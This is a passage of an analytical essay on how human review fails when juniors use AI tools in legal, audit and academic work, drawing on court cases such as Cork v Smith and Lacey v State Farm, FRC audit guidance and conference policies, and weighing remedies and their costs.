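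The junior then described the words as more of a paraphrase. The program advised quoting the real rule or rewording the passage. The junior removed the quotation marks but kept the italics and the phrase "provides as follows". The letter went out nine minutes after that last reply. By then, at least five of the program's replies had recommended checking the wording.

Neither supervisor heard about any of this, so *doubts were not passed up*. Both had also approved a version that the junior then changed, which is the weakness Crutchfield described in late edits to briefs. Mullen thought the letter would probably not have gone out in that form if the junior had told the supervisors why the quotation marks were missing. A reviewer could have acted on those warnings without knowing any insolvency law.

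### How the judge noticed

Neither Judge Mullen nor the senior associate had known of a clear rule on release, although both had looked at this area of law before. The associate took the unfamiliar rule as a sign of the junior's good research. The judge, who consulted that chapter of the rules from time to time, was surprised and looked the rule up on the official website and in a practitioner's textbook. A word search of the whole set of rules then found none of the quoted phrases.

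The letter could easily have got through. Judges in this court handle such applications as part of their daily electronic paperwork, with no time set aside for them. Nobody opposes them, so no opposing party has a reason to look for mistakes. The rule was caught because the judge happened to know the chapter and had asked the question the rule was supposed to answer.

### The second letter

On 14 April the court told Pinsent Masons that the quoted words appeared nowhere in the rules, and asked for an explanation. The junior went back to the program, which now attributed the words to paragraph 8, also wrongly. The junior then pasted in the full text of rule 12.37. The program checked the quotation against it, which three lawyers had not done, and correctly replied that the wording did not exist. It recommended admitting this frankly and withdrawing the claim.

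The junior at first rejected the apology in the program's draft and asked the program to include a reason for citing paragraph 5, which it did.

Meanwhile the senior associate asked the junior where the text had come from. She was right to ask, but she also suggested an answer by saying that if it was a summary, the letter should explain this. The junior said that it was. She replied that the letter should describe "a summary conclusion drawn from X Y and Z", with the letters as placeholders for the junior's reasoning. The junior pasted her message into the program, which replaced the placeholders with three parts of rule 12.37. The junior also pasted in a later message from her asking for a full account of how they had reached the conclusion.

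The senior associate was relying on *the preparer understanding the work*, and assumed there had been reasoning to recover. Mullen concluded, on the evidence available, that there had been none, so the senior associate's request for reasons produced new ones, written after the event. Earlier sections suggested that a reviewer can learn a lot by questioning the preparer, but that works only if the preparer has to answer. Here the senior associate sent her questions by text message, and the junior could pass them on. She later accepted that she should have talked to the junior about what had happened.

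This time she looked up the provisions cited in the second letter to make sure the references were accurate, though she was puzzled that paragraph 5 was there at all. But the letter's most serious false statement was about how the firm had written the first letter, and checking the statutes could not reveal that. The evidence was in 59 pages of chats that only the junior had read. In one reply, the program had recommended confirming that the explanation matched the actual drafting process.

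The second letter also had fewer reviewers. The senior associate wanted an urgent answer to what she thought was a misunderstanding and did not send the letter to the partner. Judge Mullen found the letter's explanation "impossible to accept" and ordered witness statements. A truthful account and an apology might have ended the matter, apart from the clients' costs.

### How far the judgment can be trusted

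Mullen made no final findings of fact about any of the three lawyers. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses, and the court had no statement from the junior, though the firm offered to arrange one. The junior might dispute parts of the account or explain them differently.

The largest open question is whether the junior was honest. Mullen wrote that the later chats might be read as an attempt to create a cover story, but thought they may well have resulted from a serious lack of care. Among other things, the junior had told the program that "we don't want to mislead". The firm had already referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and the judge left the question to that regulator. The case shows how an AI program can be used in place of research without supervisors noticing if the junior was careless, but if the junior knowingly hid the problem, much of the failure is of an older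 kind, since layered review has never coped well with a preparer who conceals things.

The messages and chats are still better evidence than most court records of this kind provide, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. The supervisors' reasons are less certain, because both gave them weeks later, when their own conduct was in question, and saying "the partner had checked it" spreads the blame.

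### Drafts that pass between firms

The three lawyers at Pinsent Masons worked in the same department, but in Lacey v State Farm, a 2025 American insurance case, the AI material passed from one firm to another. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who used it in the brief without knowing that he had used AI. According to the court-appointed special master, a retired judge, nobody at either firm checked the citations. About 9 of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. When the special master queried those two, the lawyers removed them and refiled the brief with other errors still in it. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

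An outline is awkward to review because the sender may regard it as rough notes that the recipient will check, while the recipient may regard it as a colleague's research. Each can then honestly believe that the other is responsible for checking it. The invented cases did not require anyone to lie or ignore a warning in order to reach the special master.

A patent case in Kansas went wrong in a similar way, although the lawyer who used AI knew the citations needed checking. The client's team included two firms and local counsel from a third, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. The lawyer who drafted most of the brief said he had added AI-generated citations on 4 July 2025 and had "intended but failed to check" them (*Lexos Media IP LLC v Overstock.com Inc. Response to Show Cause Order*, 2026). Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In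 Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the judge fined him $5,000, revoked his permission to appear in that court and fined two co-counsel at another firm $3,000 each.

Lawyers who share a case may not expect to check one another's citations. In the *Iovino Declaration*, a lawyer who took sole responsibility for errors in a June 2024 filing said that co-counsel are not expected to do so. His statement protected his colleagues, so it is not neutral evidence about the profession. But a drafter and a co-signer would need to share the understanding he described for an error like the one in Kansas to get through.

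Courts have been more lenient with lawyers who had little time to review a filing. In a federal case in Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. His name on the brief was almost no evidence that anyone had checked it.

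### Firms that already had a policy

Pinsent Masons had an AI policy when the letters went out. It warned that AI output could be believable but entirely made up, and it required a qualified person to check AI-assisted work "in the usual way". The two supervisors' usual check evidently did not include opening a rule that a junior had quoted, and neither supervisor knew that this work was AI-assisted.

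Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, had AI training and a policy of checking AI output when AI errors got into one of its court filings in April 2026. Another firm filed a brief with bad citations even though, by its own account, it had a stricter policy. It told the court that it barred employees from using AI to draft legal documents and reminded them of this in training every year, ComplexDiscovery reports. The firm did not attach the policy, and one judge noted that it had never explained how the policy reached its lawyers. The firm proposed leaving the brief on file with the bad citations blacked out, but the judges struck out the whole brief and referred the matter to the disciplinary authorities.

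These cases show that a policy and a training course aren't enough. Policies may still be stopping other bad filings, which wouldn't appear in court records.

### When the senior lawyer is the preparer

In Leiske v Kidd, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the partner who signed the brief had used an AI search tool himself to draft and condense arguments, then left the citation checks to a junior attorney and a paralegal. This reversed the usual order of review. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the partner chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, and was leading a pilot of the tool, which the firm hadn't approved for general use.

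Two junior people therefore had to catch errors made by the partner who gave them the work. He also knew far more about AI than the supervisors in London, one of whom had never heard of hallucinations (made-up information that AI presents as fact). His expertise may have made him more confident in the tool, or it may have made no difference, and a single case can't show which.

Opposing counsel spotted the errors within five days. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the day after the errors came to light, the firm filed a letter admitting that nobody had verified the AI output and attributing the oversight to a paralegal's review. The firm also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but kept the statements. One passage still cited a 2002 decision for a principle about the financial interests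 of company fiduciaries, but that decision concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain the principle.

The junior in London had made almost the same edit. Removing the quotation marks fixes the most visible part of the error, because it withdraws the claim that a court or legislature used those exact words, but readers will still believe that the source supports the statement. Someone who corrects a citation without opening the case can do little more than remove the quotation marks.

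Will ordered the lawyer and the firm to explain themselves, and wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* reports that in November 2026 the court fined the lawyer $2,500 for lack of care and did not penalise the firm. How the errors got through is partly in dispute. Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* reports that another firm alleged inconsistencies in the explanation given to the court.

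Explanations of this kind call for caution, because lawyers give them when they have the most to lose. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who filed invented quotations, then told the court he had submitted a draft by mistake and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's ethics office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. If Pinsent Masons had not handed over the chats, its "summary" explanation might have been just as hard to disprove.

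### A report that never went to court

Outside the courts, nobody has a formal duty to look for errors in a finished report. Deloitte Australia charged the government's employment department about A$440,000 for a 2025 report on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The published version cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte later issued a corrected version, disclosed in it that a language model had helped produce the report, and refunded part of the fee.

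Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book supposedly by a colleague of his, on a subject outside her field. He knew she had not written it. Like Judge Mullen, he did not need to suspect AI in advance, because he knew the subject well enough to be surprised. The consultants who reviewed the report and the officials who accepted it presumably knew less about who had written what in Australian public law.

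Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true. If so, the report's conclusions never depended on the nonexistent works, and citing them made the conclusions appear to have more scholarly support than they had. We can't tell from the refund which reviewers saw the references or what they did with them, so the case is much weaker evidence about layers of review than Cork v Smith.

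### What a collection of caught errors can show

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. Many of the litigants in it had no lawyer. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, had counted 114 American cases involving a lawyer or paralegal by October 2025, and courts have dealt with many more since. Rodriguez (2026) describes an "alarming rise" in such filings by lawyers in federal courts.

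A rise could equally mean that reviewers are getting worse, that more lawyers use AI, or that judges and opponents now look for these errors. The database is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations their colleagues removed before filing.

If reviewers inside law firms had stopped half of all drafts with invented citations, the 114 cases would be what was left of 228 bad drafts. If they had stopped 95%, the same 114 cases would be what was left of 2,280. Court records would look the same either way, so we can't tell from them how good the review was. Both calculations also assume that courts notice every bad filing, which they surely don't.

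In Cork v Smith, Lacey, Leiske and the Deloitte affair, someone outside the firm found the errors. This is less damning than it sounds, because it follows from how such cases become public. When a senior associate looks up a cited rule, finds that it is invented and sends the letter back, the error doesn't appear in a judgment.

An opposing party has every reason to look for errors in a filing but may still miss many of them. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noticed false citations in a company's motion and waited to see whether the other side would also use false citations. It did not, but it flagged only one non-existent quotation in the motion, even though the court called the motion's false citations or quotations "readily apparent". The lawyer responsible for the motion admitted that she had wrongly relied on others' work, and dismissed the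 firm's junior attorney. Other juniors who hear of the dismissal may become more careful with AI, or less willing to admit to using it.

Most known cases also involve errors that are easy to prove. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), courts distinguish plainly fake cases and quotations from "trickier" misstatements of real ones. Misstatements are harder to recognise, as in the earlier spot-check example, and invented cases may be getting rarer. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements attributed to real cases.

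Cork v Smith illustrates the bias. Rule 12.37 does contain a catch-all clause, which lets applicants ask for other orders that are "necessary or expedient". Judge Mullen doubted that it covered release, but he had heard no argument on the point and noted that views differed. If the program had based the first letter on that clause, and the junior had still forwarded it unchecked, the court would have received an arguable submission from a solicitor who had not opened the rules. That would probably have led to an ordinary exchange about the law, and nobody outside the firm would have heard about the failure to check.

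### Whether the review was already weak

Some readers will argue that supervisors had stopped opening the sources long ago, and that AI merely produced errors bad enough for people to notice. Cork v Smith partly supports this, since the rule was on a free government website and two experienced solicitors approved the letter without looking. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) calls the case one of delegation, in which the last person to delegate did so to an AI system. The English court in Ayinde, a 2025 case on which Judge Mullen relied, similarly compared checking AI research to checking a trainee's.

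Whether a light review is adequate depends on who or what prepared the work. Folsom, in *Bogus AI-Generated Case Citations Abound*, points out that a person can invent a case only by deciding to lie, whereas a lawyer can file a case invented by AI without lying. Few junior solicitors would make up a paragraph of legislation and send it to a judge who was certain to examine it. A supervisor who trusted a junior's quotations was therefore relying on the junior's honesty, which was usually safe, but now the supervisor also has to rely on the junior having opened the source.

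The "already weak" reading fits the second letter better than the first. A human junior who had misquoted a rule from memory might also have offered a convenient explanation, and a hurried supervisor might have accepted it if she had suggested it herself. AI made that letter quicker to write and more elaborate, but the failure to find out what had really happened did not depend on AI. Before 2022, lawyers could also have removed quotation marks without rereading the case.

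Researchers could test how weak review used to be. They could take a random sample of briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, check every quotation and citation, and compare the error rates with those in recent briefs from the same firms. If the old briefs contained many misquotations and misused cases, supervisors had been missing them. If they contained few, either the juniors had been careful or the reviewers had been catching their mistakes, and researchers would need the firms' earlier drafts to tell which.

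## What regulators, courts and conferences now ask reviewers to check

Regulators, courts and conference organisers are writing rules for AI-assisted work without waiting for a study like that. Their rules are good evidence of what they think reviewers can no longer take for granted, but much weaker evidence that the new checks work, because most of the rules are too recent for anyone to have measured the results.

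### Testing a tool instead of reading all its output

In March 2026 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance for the teams at audit firms that build AI tools and write the instructions for using them. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to an audit into three categories:

- The output is deficient, for instance because the tool invents, omits or distorts information.
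- The output is sound, but someone misuses it. An auditor might ask a tool to find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts, then treat the answer as a summary of everything in them.
- The firm's method is at fault, for example because it treats the output as stronger evidence than it is.

A reviewer can find invented or distorted information by comparing the draft with its sources. Misuse and faulty methods can make an audit unreliable even when the output is entirely correct.

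The FRC describes four ways to reduce the risk of deficient output. *Design* includes splitting a task into steps and making the tool cite its sources. In *certification*, the firm tests the tool on ordinary, unusual and deliberately awkward cases. *Staff education and governance* includes training staff and, for some tools, allowing them to use only prompts written by specialists. *Human review and oversight* covers the checks people make while the tool is in use.

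Firms may trade these off against one another. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that they may review its output less. If staff write their own prompts, central tests predict the tool's behaviour less well, so more review may be appropriate. A firm may tolerate a higher risk of deficient output if using the tool still makes a wrong audit opinion less likely than the alternatives would.

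Auditors often check a company's revenue by testing a sample of its contracts, chosen because they look risky. In one of the two worked examples, an AI tool selects this sample. It reads all the contracts and extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some indicators are simple, such as a refund clause or a very long term. Others need judgment, such as whether control passes to the customer over time, and the tool evaluates each of these with a separate prompt. It then calculates a risk score for every contract, and the auditors themselves test those above a threshold.

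By default, nobody checks how the tool sorted each contract. The auditors consider whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and the tool flags uncertain classifications for a person to resolve. The FRC concludes that the tool's accuracy in testing is a good proxy for its accuracy in use.

That makes the tests important, because everyday work mainly reveals when the tool has selected a harmless contract. Auditors open the selected contracts, but nobody routinely opens a risky one that the tool left out. The FRC tells auditors to stay alert for signs of trouble among the contracts left out. A firm could also test a few of these at random, but it would have to pool the samples from many audits to learn much. If the tool leaves out 400 contracts and four of them are misstated, a random sample of 20 has only about a 19% chance of including any of the four.

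Lijo calculates that it takes 352 error-free checks to show an error rate below 0.85%. That much testing is impractical for one partner with one brief, but a large firm that will use the same tool on thousands of audits can reasonably do it. The firm may have to repeat the tests when the supplier updates the model.

In the other worked example, a tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them. The imaginary firm considers a more elaborate tool that might make this unnecessary, but doubts that current models are consistent enough. The guidance permits firms to review each output less, but gives no error rate at which they may do so. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the firm and the partner remain fully responsible for the quality of the audit.

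The working group behind the FRC's guidance included representatives of eight audit firms, and the guidance best suits firms like theirs. *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, quotes ICAEW's head of data analytics, Ian Pay, who points out that smaller firms don't have specialist technology and methodology teams. They will rely heavily on outside suppliers. Daniel Clark, who chairs the ICAEW technology board, was disappointed that the guidance contains so little on automation bias, people's tendency to believe what a machine produces. If auditors accept the tool's answers too readily, their remaining review provides less assurance than the firm assumed when it decided how much testing to do.

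### What American auditors have instead

The PCAOB's next big change, a more general standard on firms' systems of quality control, takes effect on December 15, 2026, according to Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reports that the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job. A manager can't work out from that how many shipping records to open. The PCAOB's supervision standard ties the depth of review to each person's knowledge, skill and ability, which is hard to apply when a person hands in a draft that software wrote. The British guidance at least suggests that test results for the tool could take the place of knowing the junior.

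American auditors also have a practice aid that the American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, issued in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports its warning that AI can distort evidence and judgments unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism. The aid also advises auditors to find out early how far the client relies on AI. If an AI system produced a client's schedule and nobody at the client checked it, a junior might carefully match forty invoices to it without learning any more about the facts.

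### Lawyers who rely on someone else's research

Courts have mostly insisted that a lawyer check the sources. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court in London considered two cases together. In the first, a very junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a man seeking temporary housing. She denied using AI. In the judges' view, either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. The law centre that instructed her didn't check barristers' citations, because it relied on their expertise.

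In the second case, a solicitor relied on legal research by his client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a bank. The client had used AI tools, among other sources. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. Another barrister had seen the documents and advised against making the application, but hadn't pointed out the fakes.

The judges held that lawyers who research the law with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The same duty applies to lawyers who "rely on the work of others who have done so", just as it would if they relied on a trainee. A lawyer may not know that a colleague used AI, so the safest way to comply is to check everyone's research this way. The head of the law centre has since told his staff to check every citation from any barrister.

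The judges found that the law centre's paralegal had done nothing wrong, since she had passed everything on to her supervisor or the barrister and followed instructions. They referred her supervisor to his regulator, partly over whether he had made sure that the barrister was competent to do the work. They also expected managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures against misuse of AI, and warned that courts would ask about these measures in future cases.

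The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, a July 2024 interpretation of its model rules, is more flexible about work that doesn't go to court. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set and found them accurate. This resembles the British regulator's trade-off between testing and review. For court filings, though, lawyers must review the AI's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors.

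A California appeal court went further in July 2026, in Del Biaggio v Bansen. A lawyer had used AI during breaks in another trial to add quotations to a brief, and some of them were fictitious. He said he had asked his paralegal to verify them, but she had checked an earlier draft and thought he had already verified the quotations himself. According to the extracts in Reason, the judges held that having the paralegal verify them would have been inadequate even if she had done so, because the state bar's guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output. They fined him $1,500. They also thought he should have been suspicious when AI produced quotations that made exactly his point, because he hadn't found them in his own research. The senior associate in Cork v Smith had missed the same warning sign.

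A careful paralegal can look up a case as well as a lawyer can, and in the audit experiments staff auditors were better than seniors at finding mechanical errors, so a lawyer may be no better at spotting a fake. The stronger reason for the rule is that somebody has to decide whether a real case supports the argument. The judges relied on an earlier California decision that lawyers must read the authorities they cite to make that judgment. California Attorney's Fees' *Appeal Sanctions, Paralegal Time, Reasonableness Of Fees* reports that in the same decision the judges also held that a contract covering "attorney's fees" could cover a paralegal's time, so they weren't dismissing paralegals' work in general.

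Some judges now also expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. A Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't looked up an opponent's citations to cases that didn't exist, according to the ABA Journal. The court wrote that it "should not be left as the last line of defense". Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to find mistakes, but their own clients pay for the checking.

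### Authors who may not understand their own proofs

In theoretical computer science, the worry is less about errors in AI-generated papers than about researchers submitting results they don't understand. The organisers of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. In their view, someone who submits such a paper probably couldn't answer basic questions about it, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

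The 2027 rules therefore require evidence about the authors as well as the proof. Nobody may author more than five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names and are public from the start, partly because the organisers want people to take responsibility for finished work. STOC's call for papers allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantive use.

Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the work. AI may help with the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This could hurt an author who understands the proof but is nervous or struggles to speak English.

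The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, or perhaps many more without new policies. The public list from STOC shows 1,665. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit of five papers per person, so the total doesn't prove that the limit failed. But the limit still lets people who used to submit one paper submit four. If one committee member watched each video, at 25 minutes each, the 99 members would each spend about seven hours watching.

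The organisers call all of this an experiment. They could learn a good deal from it by asking reviewers to guess from the video how well an author understands the paper, then comparing those guesses with how well the author answers questions at the conference.

### What each remedy could restore

The rules so far use six kinds of remedy between them. Each addresses one or two of the five assumptions:

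| Remedy | Assumption it addresses | Main cost | Easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | The preparer consulted the sources; doubts are passed up | Keeping and reading long, often confidential logs | Use AI on a private account |
| Sources attached to claims | The preparer consulted the sources | Finding and linking each passage | Attach a real source that nobody has read |
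| Oral explanation | The preparer understands the work | Time for both sides | Rehearse a script written by AI |
| Disclosure of AI use | Visible quality reflects care | Possible penalties for honest people | Say nothing, or put the same notice on everything |
| Named responsibility for checking | The layers do not all miss the same errors | The named person's time and liability | Sign without checking |
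| Independent rework of a sample | The layers do not all miss the same errors | Doing part of the work twice | Use the same AI model, or pick easy items |

*Provenance records* have been useful in real disputes, but only after something had gone wrong. The chats in Cork v Smith revealed warnings that no supervisor had seen. In Ayinde, a paralegal seemed to have written a misleading email, but notes and internal emails cleared the paralegal by showing that the barrister had worded it. A manager with forty workpapers to review won't read 59 pages of chat for each one, so a short list of the files the tool failed to open and the warnings it gave would be more useful. None of the experiments described earlier tested whether reviewers with such a list catch more errors.

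*Attaching sources to claims* makes the claims easier for a reviewer to check. In the board-minutes example, software divides the minutes into numbered passages, and the AI has to cite the relevant passage for each point in its summary. The FRC expects this to reduce fabrication as well as help reviewers, but gives no figures. References can also reassure people who never open them, as the Deloitte report showed. It would help if software copied the cited passage from the source and displayed it beside the claim, since a language model that supplies both the claim and the passage could invent both.

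Asking for an *oral explanation* has indirect support from the experiment in which programmers with similar code scored very differently on a quiz about it. A recorded talk is weaker evidence of understanding than a live conversation, because nobody can ask a follow-up question. Written answers are weaker still, since the junior can paste the questions into the AI system, as happened in Cork v Smith. For an ordinary workpaper, five minutes of unscripted questions may be enough, and the junior may mention a doubt that isn't in the file. However, a good explanation doesn't show that every figure is right.

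Disclosing AI use can help reviewers stop treating polish as a sign of care, though it can't make polish a sign of care again. Disclosure may hurt honest people, given the penalties described earlier, but bans have worked poorly. The organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 and will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take responsibility, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026). A notice that only mentions AI use leaves out what a reviewer most needs to know, which is what the AI did and whether anyone checked the result. The web version of the FRC factsheet warns that an AI tool converted the page from a PDF and that no human verified the result, so anyone who needs the exact wording knows to open the original.

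*Named responsibility* has the best experimental support of the six, from the monitoring experiment with individual feedback and the AI teams with a safety lead, although neither involved professional review of AI drafts. In both cases, the responsible party could do the checking. A signature alone is not enough. Above the Law's *It's Not an AI Hallucination, It's Lazy Editing of a Human Paralegal* (2026) describes a lawyer who reviewed only the first draft of a brief he signed. A paralegal changed the citations after that review, but the lawyer told the court that he had "thoroughly reviewed" the brief. In a more useful sign-off, the reviewer would list the version and sources they opened.

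*Independent rework* means doing some items again without looking at the first answer. For example, the FRC suggests that an auditor could draw up their own list of risks and compare it with the AI's. This guards against being steered by someone else's conclusion, as happened to the auditors who heard the partner's view first. It can also expose invented records. The evidence for its value is mixed. The extra repetition in Asare and McDaniel's audit experiment uncovered no more errors in individual items, and small samples miss rare errors.

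### Whether checking cancels the saving

If a senior person has to recheck everything, AI may save nothing. Suppose an associate who costs $200 an hour spends ten hours on a brief with 40 citations, including eight hours reading the cases. A partner who costs $800 an hour reviews it for one hour, so the brief costs $2,800. With AI, the associate produces a draft in an hour, but nobody has read the cases. If the partner reads all 40, at twelve minutes each, in addition to the usual one-hour review, the brief costs $7,400.

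If the associate reads the cases instead, the work costs $2,600. That still saves hardly anything, because most of the original ten hours went on reading. A firm that reports a large saving on such a brief has probably stopped reading many of the cases.

Software can do mechanical checks, such as confirming that a case exists and that a quotation matches the original. In March 2026 a federal appeals court reminded lawyers that they can run a whole brief through the legal databases Westlaw or LexisNexis to check its citations (Berman, 2026, *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*). According to the FRC, audit firms already have tools that match supporting documents to samples and check the arithmetic in accounts. A program that simply compares two texts has different weaknesses from a language model, so it is less likely to repeat the drafting model's mistake.

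If software checks all 40 citations and the associate reads only the ten cases on which the argument depends, the brief costs about $1,400, half the original price, plus a small amount for the software. For the 30 unread cases, the check covers only their existence and wording. It would therefore pass a kind of filing that Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes as increasingly common, in which the cases are real and the language is confident but no lawyer seems to have engaged with the research.

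California's rule that lawyers read the authorities they cite also allows little of this saving, unless lawyers cite fewer cases. Citing fewer might improve briefs, because a brief that needs 10 cases often gains little from another 30. In auditing, the equivalent would be to let software match all 40 invoices and have the junior spend the time on the two that arrived late. The software's tick would have to look different from the junior's, or the manager might again believe that a person had opened the shipping records.
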